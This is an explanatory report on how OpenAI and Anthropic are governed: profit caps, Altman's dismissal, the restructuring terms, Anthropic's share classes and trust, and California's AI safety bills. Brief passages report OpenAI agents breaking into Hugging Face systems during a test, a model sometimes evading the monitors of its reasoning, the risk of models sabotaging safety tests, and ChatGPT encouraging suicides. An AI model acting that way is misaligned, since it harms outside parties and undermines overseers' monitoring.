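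According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, investors' returns were capped at 100 times their original stake, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI planned lower caps for later investors but has not published the details.

Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with all returns capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 trillion. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive under that cap with what it would receive as an ordinary shareholder with 26%, its stake when OpenAI removed the caps. Investors receive the rest.

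| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The example leaves out a stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held in 2023 and extra shares it may receive under the new structure. With these numbers, the nonprofit is better off without the cap until total profit passes about $1.35 trillion, and much worse off beyond that. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* uses estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to consider an extreme case in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit nearly all of it. A 26% stake would give the nonprofit about $8 trillion.

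A cap on investors' returns also weakens the incentive to race, because investors gain nothing from profits above the cap. But OpenAI was still losing money and would have had to earn a trillion dollars before its cap applied, so the cap couldn't have reduced the pressure to race.

Altman argued in May 2025 that the profit caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many. Obsolete replies that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors probably wouldn't fight to remove them unless they thought that was possible. Investors may also have wanted ordinary shares because those are easier to value and sell. OpenAI told California's attorney general that its nonprofit governance had kept many potential investors away. OpenAI had also made the change urgent itself by accepting money on condition that it restructure, and it might have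 owed investors $26.6 billion if it didn't.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chair, and he resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

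The directors were within their rights, and no investor or employee had a vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. It already had rights to OpenAI's existing models and operated the computers that ran them, so it could have rebuilt much of the company in-house. Reuters reported that some investors considered suing.

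By Monday Sutskever had signed the employees' letter. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

Accounts of why the board dismissed Altman differ. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it that he owned the company's start-up fund. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or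 the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation. The accounts are partly compatible, since directors who don't trust what an executive tells them about safety can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them.

The board could remove Altman quickly, but it couldn't make employees stay at OpenAI without him. Another nonprofit board might not lose such a fight. This one gave employees almost no explanation, surprised its largest partner and had no successor whom the staff accepted. A board that held back a single model and published the test results behind its decision would be asking employees to accept a delay, which is much less than losing their leader and perhaps their share sale.

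### The plan to separate the nonprofit, and the retreat

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, days after the leaders of the company's long-term safety team left. The committee included Altman and was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Morris (2024) reports in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left the committee that September and that it gained the power to delay launches.

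That same month, news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI published the plan in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with a staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, a list that did not include AI safety.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware polices whether charities incorporated there serve their beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state. After pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, though the company would still remove its profit caps. In September the two officials wrote to the board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged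 suicides and murderous delusions. They called recent deaths "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced changes for users in mental-health crises. It completed the restructuring the next day.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain, founded by former OpenAI employees and lawyers, compared the old structure with the plan and the outcome. This table condenses its comparison:

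| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | The company's own board, appointed by the nonprofit |
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance them at best | Mission alone on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance them |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
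| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |

When the restructuring was completed, Microsoft owned about 27% of the new company, a stake worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors together owned about 47%. Altman reportedly took no shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Later funding rounds have raised OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion and have probably reduced all the original ownership percentages.

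Microsoft gained too. Under the old deal, it would have lost access to new technology once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Its rights now run until 2032 and include AGI.

### What the attorneys general made binding

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains four main protections:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
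- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors.
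- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same conditions. The rule on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary PBC law, under which directors balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. A director who approved a dangerous model because OpenAI was losing customers to a rival would break that rule, unless they could explain how keeping those customers served the mission.

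The notice requirement is weaker than a veto. It gives the attorney general three weeks to examine a change, at OpenAI's expense, and to sue if necessary. The memorandum requires advance notice of changes to the committee's authority but sets no minimum period for that notice. The nonprofit holds its control through special shares, which its board can give up. However, both sides must consent to end the agreement, so OpenAI can't leave it on its own.

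### Directors with two jobs

When the change was completed, every director of the company also sat on the nonprofit's board. Only the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The committee's other three members (D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman) therefore had to judge releases purely by the mission in one role and run a business in the other. The memorandum requires annual training on these duties, but a director who spends most meetings hearing about customers and revenue will find it hard to set them aside in a committee meeting.

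Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Obsolete points out that three of the directors OpenAI calls independent run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work. Two of them are D'Angelo and Taylor, who co-founded Sierra and chairs both boards.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also warns that shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. This looks like a smaller problem because the nonprofit would choose the replacements, and removals would be hard to pass. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its original 26% against a removal, holders of 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft could then block the removal by also voting against it.

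The nonprofit's financial stake in OpenAI creates a more serious conflict. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presents the stake as an advantage because OpenAI's commercial success will pay for charitable work. But if delaying a model cut a $1.25 trillion valuation by 1%, the nonprofit's 26% stake would lose about $3.3 billion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will add to the pressure to hurry, because the nonprofit collects only if the shares rise tenfold within 15 years. However, OpenAI's wording, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, is "after 15 years". If the price counts only at the end of that period, the warrant rewards lasting success more than speed.

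### What counts as safety, and who can sue

The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", except to include everything the committee does in its official role. A board resolution from September 2024 describes the committee's authority in more detail, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain asked for it in November 2025. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns went well beyond threats to human existence. Fortune (2025) gives a chatbot that damages people's mental health as an example of what the committee could stop.

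Even read broadly, the rule doesn't cover some decisions in which money and the mission conflict. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, so directors may weigh shareholders' interests when OpenAI opposes a safety law. Job losses probably fall outside the rule as well. An AI agent can replace a support team without malfunctioning or helping a criminal, in which case the directors would only have to balance the workers' interests against the revenue.

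The committee oversees both the development and the deployment of models and can demand safeguards, but the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases. The unpublished resolution may determine whether the committee could also stop a training run or OpenAI's internal use of a dangerous model. Many OpenAI employees now worry about such internal models.

The two attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcement. They can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreed terms or if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the public. They also meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and company executives at least quarterly. Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Large shareholders can sue the company's directors, but someone harmed by a model can't enforce the memorandum.

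It would be easy to prove that a promise to give notice had been broken, but much harder to prove that committee members had approved a model for the sake of revenue, because they could say they believed it was safe. Not For Private Gain therefore recommends that the attorneys general demand written records of the committee's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision.

### How critics and OpenAI judge the deal

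Not For Private Gain calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write that statement, judged it similarly in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded a week after OpenAI completed the restructuring. He thought the committee had real powers, but doubted that four part-time volunteers without their own staff could oversee a company with thousands of employees, or would dare to block a product worth billions. He called the loss of the nonprofit's claim on AGI "poignant" and the outcome "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

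OpenAI argues that the nonprofit kept control and gained money. Taylor wrote that the new structure had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and that talks with the attorneys general had improved it. The Foundation made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. The company could also raise the capital for more computing power.

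Critics answer that the nonprofit sold its rights too cheaply. According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have been more than half the company. The attorneys general had independent financial advisers examine the terms, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but nobody can say with confidence what a claim on profits beyond a trillion dollars was worth. Obsolete objects on different grounds: the law should have allowed the change only if it served the mission better than the old structure did. It's hard to see how giving up control of AGI met that test, unless OpenAI would otherwise have run out of money.

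The old structure gave the nonprofit complete control on paper, but in November 2023 the board couldn't survive a dispute with its own staff and Microsoft. The committee has narrower powers, but they are backed by two state governments. Not For Private Gain concedes that the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more closely than before, because they now have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask questions.

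### The committee's first year

In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. It also delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

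OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after concluding that the new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra obeyed security restrictions better than the previous model. But when testers pushed it to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

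The committee exists to make decisions like these, yet neither of OpenAI's posts about Astra mentions it, and there is no publicly known case of it overruling the company's managers. It could still have influenced them, since managers who expect a veto may delay a model before the committee has to use one. But they may also have acted for other reasons, such as alarm among customers and politicians after the break-in. Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the new structure had faced its "most significant test yet" nine months after the restructuring. Outsiders can't judge how the structure performed unless OpenAI discloses what the committee asked for and when.

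The committee gained expertise in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to it and to the foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, later founded a nonprofit that studies alignment, and has advised the US government on testing advanced models. He will attend the company's board meetings without a vote. His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the company's board. He is also the kind of safety expert Whitmer had hoped for.

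Progress on staffing has been slower. Whitmer and Not For Private Gain both wanted the Foundation to hire an independent chief executive. The Foundation announced a search in March, but Inside Philanthropy (2026) found that the Foundation had named nobody by the middle of the year.

Neither attorney general appears to have taken OpenAI to court over the terms. Much of their supervision happens in private meetings, so the absence of a lawsuit could mean that OpenAI is complying or that the attorneys general are settling problems quietly.

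### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival, xAI, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. He lost in May 2026 after the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. The verdict removed a threat to the restructuring but did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

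Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. By the end of June it was considering a delay until 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth stayed strong.

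In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing safety. He told Fortune's editor-in-chief that listing now would be "ill-advised" and that OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this, when it might have to act against its shareholders' interests (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The safety concerns were real, since OpenAI had just paused training and would soon hold back a model. But OpenAI had already been leaning towards a delay for months for financial reasons, so the decision is weak evidence that the structure made it put safety first.

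A listing would bring in many more shareholders who care mainly about the share price, and OpenAI's computing plans would make it costly to disappoint them. The nonprofit would still appoint the directors, and the committee would keep its powers. Shareholders could also sue the directors over the mission more easily, because they need a far smaller stake to do so when a PBC is listed.

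## Anthropic's trust, its founders and its stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but it has no nonprofit parent. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, and the seven founders have a majority of the votes on almost everything else that stockholders decide. Outside shareholders therefore have little power to make Anthropic move faster, but it is less clear who could slow it down if the founders wanted to speed up.

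### Five classes of stock

In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
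| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%. The founders had no extra votes before the listing. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company wanted to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

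Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders therefore own about a tenth of the company but have roughly 55% or more of the general votes, because their Class A shares count too. A founder could give away 98% of their Class A shares and still have a say over the Class F share.

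But if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders backed a proposal by 60% to 40%, for example, the founders' 50.1% would split the same way and the proposal would pass. Outside shareholders can therefore win a vote only when the founders are divided.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts filed with the prospectus, two charities holding Anthropic shares have irrevocably handed their votes to Dario Amodei, and employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

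### Who elects the seven directors

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The founders' votes decide the other three seats, including one that outside investors with preferred stock filled by themselves until the listing.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so a single vacancy among its seats removes its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), lists the directors as of early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been vacant since May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The company's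 charter at the time gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a 3–3 tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. So for those five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei if his sister and Razavi had sided with him.

Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves some room for exceptions.

Because one body elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independence. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. That helps keep them independent of the founders. But neither has made a career in AI, so they need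 good advice from people who have, and most of those people work for Anthropic's managers.

### What the trustees can see and order

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its managers and investors, and they own no shares in the company.

The trustees can't run the company, however. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it could probably do so only through its directors or through the few approvals that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) reserves for it.

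The trustees also have limited rights to information. In October the charter required Anthropic to notify them before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares, neither of which covers an ordinary product launch. The RSP adds regular briefings and lets the trust ask for outside reviews. These reviews are useful because they give trustees a second opinion when they doubt a briefing, though trustees still have to know enough to doubt it.

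For three years the public couldn't read the agreement that sets out the trust's powers. Critics objected that nobody outside the company could tell whether the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has now filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with the prospectus, as Rijo reports, although it blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts.

### If the trustees want to withhold a model

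No dispute between the trust and the founders has become public, so this example is hypothetical. Anthropic has a new model that would bring in $2 billion a month. The trustees think its safeguards against misuse are too weak and want Anthropic to withhold it. All seven founders want to release it.

The trustees could ask for a briefing and an outside review, but they couldn't order Anthropic to wait. Their only direct veto would apply if Anthropic's Risk Report relied heavily on the argument that rivals were already creating the same danger, because the report would then need the trust's approval. The RSP would give the trust no veto if managers argued instead that the safeguards were good enough.

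The trustees would then need the board's support. The trust's four directors could vote to withhold the model, and since a board appoints the chief executive, they could replace Amodei if he ignored them. But like any director of a PBC, each of them must use their own judgment in weighing profit against the mission, rather than follow the trust's instructions. If one of the four found the release justified, the founders would win 4–3. The trust could remove that director and elect another, but the trustees would know that doing so at a listed company in the middle of a dispute would alarm customers and investors.

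If all four directors stand firm, the founders would have to weaken the trust itself, because their 50.1% of the general votes doesn't apply to the trust's seats. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They would probably do this by changing its powers, not by reversing a single decision. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to Popular AI, the employees' Class E stock carries votes on specified protections, so employees now have a formal part in such decisions.

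Anthropic's employees might vote either way. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, employees with shares to sell sided with him within days, and Anthropic's employees would also gain from a profitable release. But many of them reportedly doubt that their company's strongest models are safe. A vote would at least take time to organise, and the model would presumably stay unreleased until then. Employees could also threaten to quit, as OpenAI's did. Anyone who joins a competitor loses their Class E stock, but that would hardly deter them because the stock has no monetary value.

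A trust is a weak check if its opponents can overrule it, but there is a reasonable case for having some override. Fortune (2026) compares such arrangements with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept special powers after the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in a dispute over that board's decisions. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed", however much damage they did to Unilever. Trustees can also be wrong about safety, or lose interest in it. Yet Unilever controlled the assets, so it was able to get around the board in 2022 without removing anyone. It sold the Israeli part of the business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there against the board's wishes.

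### If shareholders want a model released

The roles could also be reversed, with the founders deciding to hold back a model for a year and outside shareholders wanting it released after the share price falls by a third.

Class A shareholders other than the founders would lose any vote, even if all of them voted to replace the Amodeis as directors, because the founders would still have a majority. They couldn't change who holds the trust's board seats either. To sue the directors, shareholders would need $2 million worth of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price, and many investment funds own that much. But a lawsuit would probably fail if the board had recorded good reasons for the delay.

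Anthropic's founders could also vote down a takeover. The directors of a PBC may consider more than the price when they receive an offer, and at Anthropic this freedom will matter most after the founders have gone. In comments to the Associated Press, published in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept when Elon Musk offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they thought Musk unsuited to run the company.

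Anthropic faces financial pressure even though its shareholders lack votes. Google has influence through its contract, which, according to Rijo, lets it tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach carry 13%. If Anthropic used the full amount, interest at 9% would add about $3.9 billion in a year. A long delay would leave less revenue to meet these obligations. It would also reduce the value of employees' shares and make rivals' job offers more tempting.

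Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose. A longer delay could provoke a shareholder revolt, but this has not happened.

### As the founders leave

The founders can therefore hold back a model against shareholders' wishes more easily than the trust can force the founders to do so. Much depends on who the founders are and how many remain.

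The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. If only three are left, two make a majority, so two people could eventually direct 50.1% of the general votes without owning much of the company.

After the share lapses, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to KSL, the board will also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for an investor to replace many directors at once. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust will keep its majority. If that share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but these offer little protection because they let directors decide how much weight to give the mission.

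Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Its membership supports him. In October, four of the five places were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July;
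- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

One of the first trustees was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. To judge whether a model could sabotage its own safety tests, a trustee has to understand a technical argument, often in a hurry. People with broader experience can hire specialists, though, and may be better at standing up to a chief executive.

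Bernanke's appointment is one sign that the trust may also consider AI's effect on jobs. Daniela Amodei said that his judgment would help Anthropic anticipate how AI affects workforces. The trustees could raise the subject with Anthropic's directors, who must consider people materially affected by the company's conduct. But the trustees could not stop Anthropic from selling a product on the grounds that it replaces workers.

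### What the listing raised

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first suggested to investors. The initial sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of Class N stock. Of the combined $119.5 billion, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, and existing stockholders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026).

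The shares opened at $111.50 and soon fell to around $100. Buyers paid these prices even though they got almost no control, so the founders' votes can't have put them off much. Investors in technology companies are used to such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

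Anthropic has so much cash that it won't soon have to ask shareholders for more, though its reported losses make it look more dependent on them than it is. Xinhua gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half involved no cash. As Anthropic's value rose, it had to record a higher value for notes that investors could exchange for stock. Mowshowitz estimates that the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in that period. Anthropic's computing contracts are a larger risk, because they will cost far more than the listing raised.

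### What investors learned about danger and profit

Anthropic's prospectus, unlike most, contains a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In it, Anthropic also told buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, and that its directors have more to consider than investors' returns.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down the danger, partly because its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment as a mostly ordinary problem. By his reading, the prospectus also presents "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Amodei has asked governments to slow that same process. The two positions can be consistent, because a company may want a limit on everyone and still plan to compete until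 one exists, but investors bought shares because of that business plan.

Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over an important omission. Anthropic's warnings are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave. They may still be useful in a future dispute, since shareholders would find it hard to claim that a delay for safety had surprised them.

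### The public benefit fund

Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a Public Benefit Fund and has contributed 846.8 million Class N shares. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, which implies that the whole company was worth about $1.4 trillion. Amodei once suggested a 3% charge on revenue, which would take about 34 years to raise $70 billion from Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate.

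This is a large gift, but Anthropic set up the fund itself, whereas Congress would decide who benefits from a tax. Class N shares have no votes, so the fund doesn't give the public a say in the company. The fund's wealth also depends on the share price, and a 1% fall would cost it about $700 million. This is a smaller version of the conflict that OpenAI's nonprofit faces.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth almost $20 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion. Their remaining fortunes would still depend on the company's value, but the pledge makes it less likely that greed alone would lead them to release a dangerous model.

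### Whether the founders deserve this much trust

Anthropic defends the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and presents the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* offers evidence of progress, and Daniela Amodei wrote in it that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith. The report sets out five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making sure that everyone shares in AI's benefits, and closes with comments from the trust. Delaware requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its stockholders. An annual public report goes further than the law requires, although Anthropic chose the aims and assessed its own performance.

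Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that insiders can judge this well. She told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley live in "echo chambers" where they sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. The founders' votes protect their decisions just as firmly when those beliefs are wrong. Kreps expects the test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, for example if customers leave more careful American models for Chinese ones that answer almost anything.

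Other critics doubt that any corporate structure can put safety ahead of profit. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed the prospectus with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School. After Altman's dismissal in 2023, Tallarita had argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that even inventive structures would struggle to control the profit motive. Anthropic has taken most of the votes away from people who care mainly about profit. But the profit motive can still influence the company through its employees, who own stock, its suppliers, who lend it money, and its directors, who must still consider shareholders' returns.

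### Smaller listed PBCs

Other listed PBCs are much smaller than Anthropic, so they offer little guidance. The next largest, Veeva Systems, makes software for drug companies and was worth about $40 billion in August, according to Weinberg and Pau. Anthropic was worth about 35 times as much at its offering price. The eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are smaller still.

Veeva listed in 2013 as an ordinary company and became a PBC in 2021 with its shareholders' overwhelming approval. Its founders' extra votes expired in 2023, which shows that a PBC can operate with one vote per share. But Veeva's stated purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. It makes money by doing the first, so its shareholders have had little reason to object. Warby Parker gives away glasses and Lemonade gives some leftover premiums to charity, and both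 use their giving to attract customers. Anthropic's purpose, by contrast, could require it to withhold a product that customers want.

Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, is a closer parallel for shareholder pressure. When it listed in 2015, it had a private certificate for socially responsible companies, though it wasn't a PBC. Two years later, after activist investors had bought shares and demanded higher profits, Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut about a fifth of its staff. It then gave up the certificate, because keeping it would have meant becoming a PBC. Anthropic's founders could defeat a campaign like that if four of the seven agreed.

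## California's two safety bills and the laws that followed

A trust or a nonprofit can bind only the company that sets it up. In 2024 and 2025, California's legislature passed two bills to turn the industry's safety promises into legal duties for all the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, argued that voluntary promises weren't enough because nobody knew "what kind of profit pressures those companies will face" in the future, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

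### What each bill required

This table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million of computing to train | Developers above the same number of operations, but most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
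| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such rule |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | No such rule |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Report on each new model | Statement to the attorney general within 30 days of release | Public report no later than release |
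| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's training cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could help a novice make a nerve agent. SB 1047 would have barred the release if the remaining risk was unreasonable, whatever the company's own plan allowed. Under SB 53, the company may release the model if its plan allows it, as long as it publishes a summary of the tests and doesn't lie about them.

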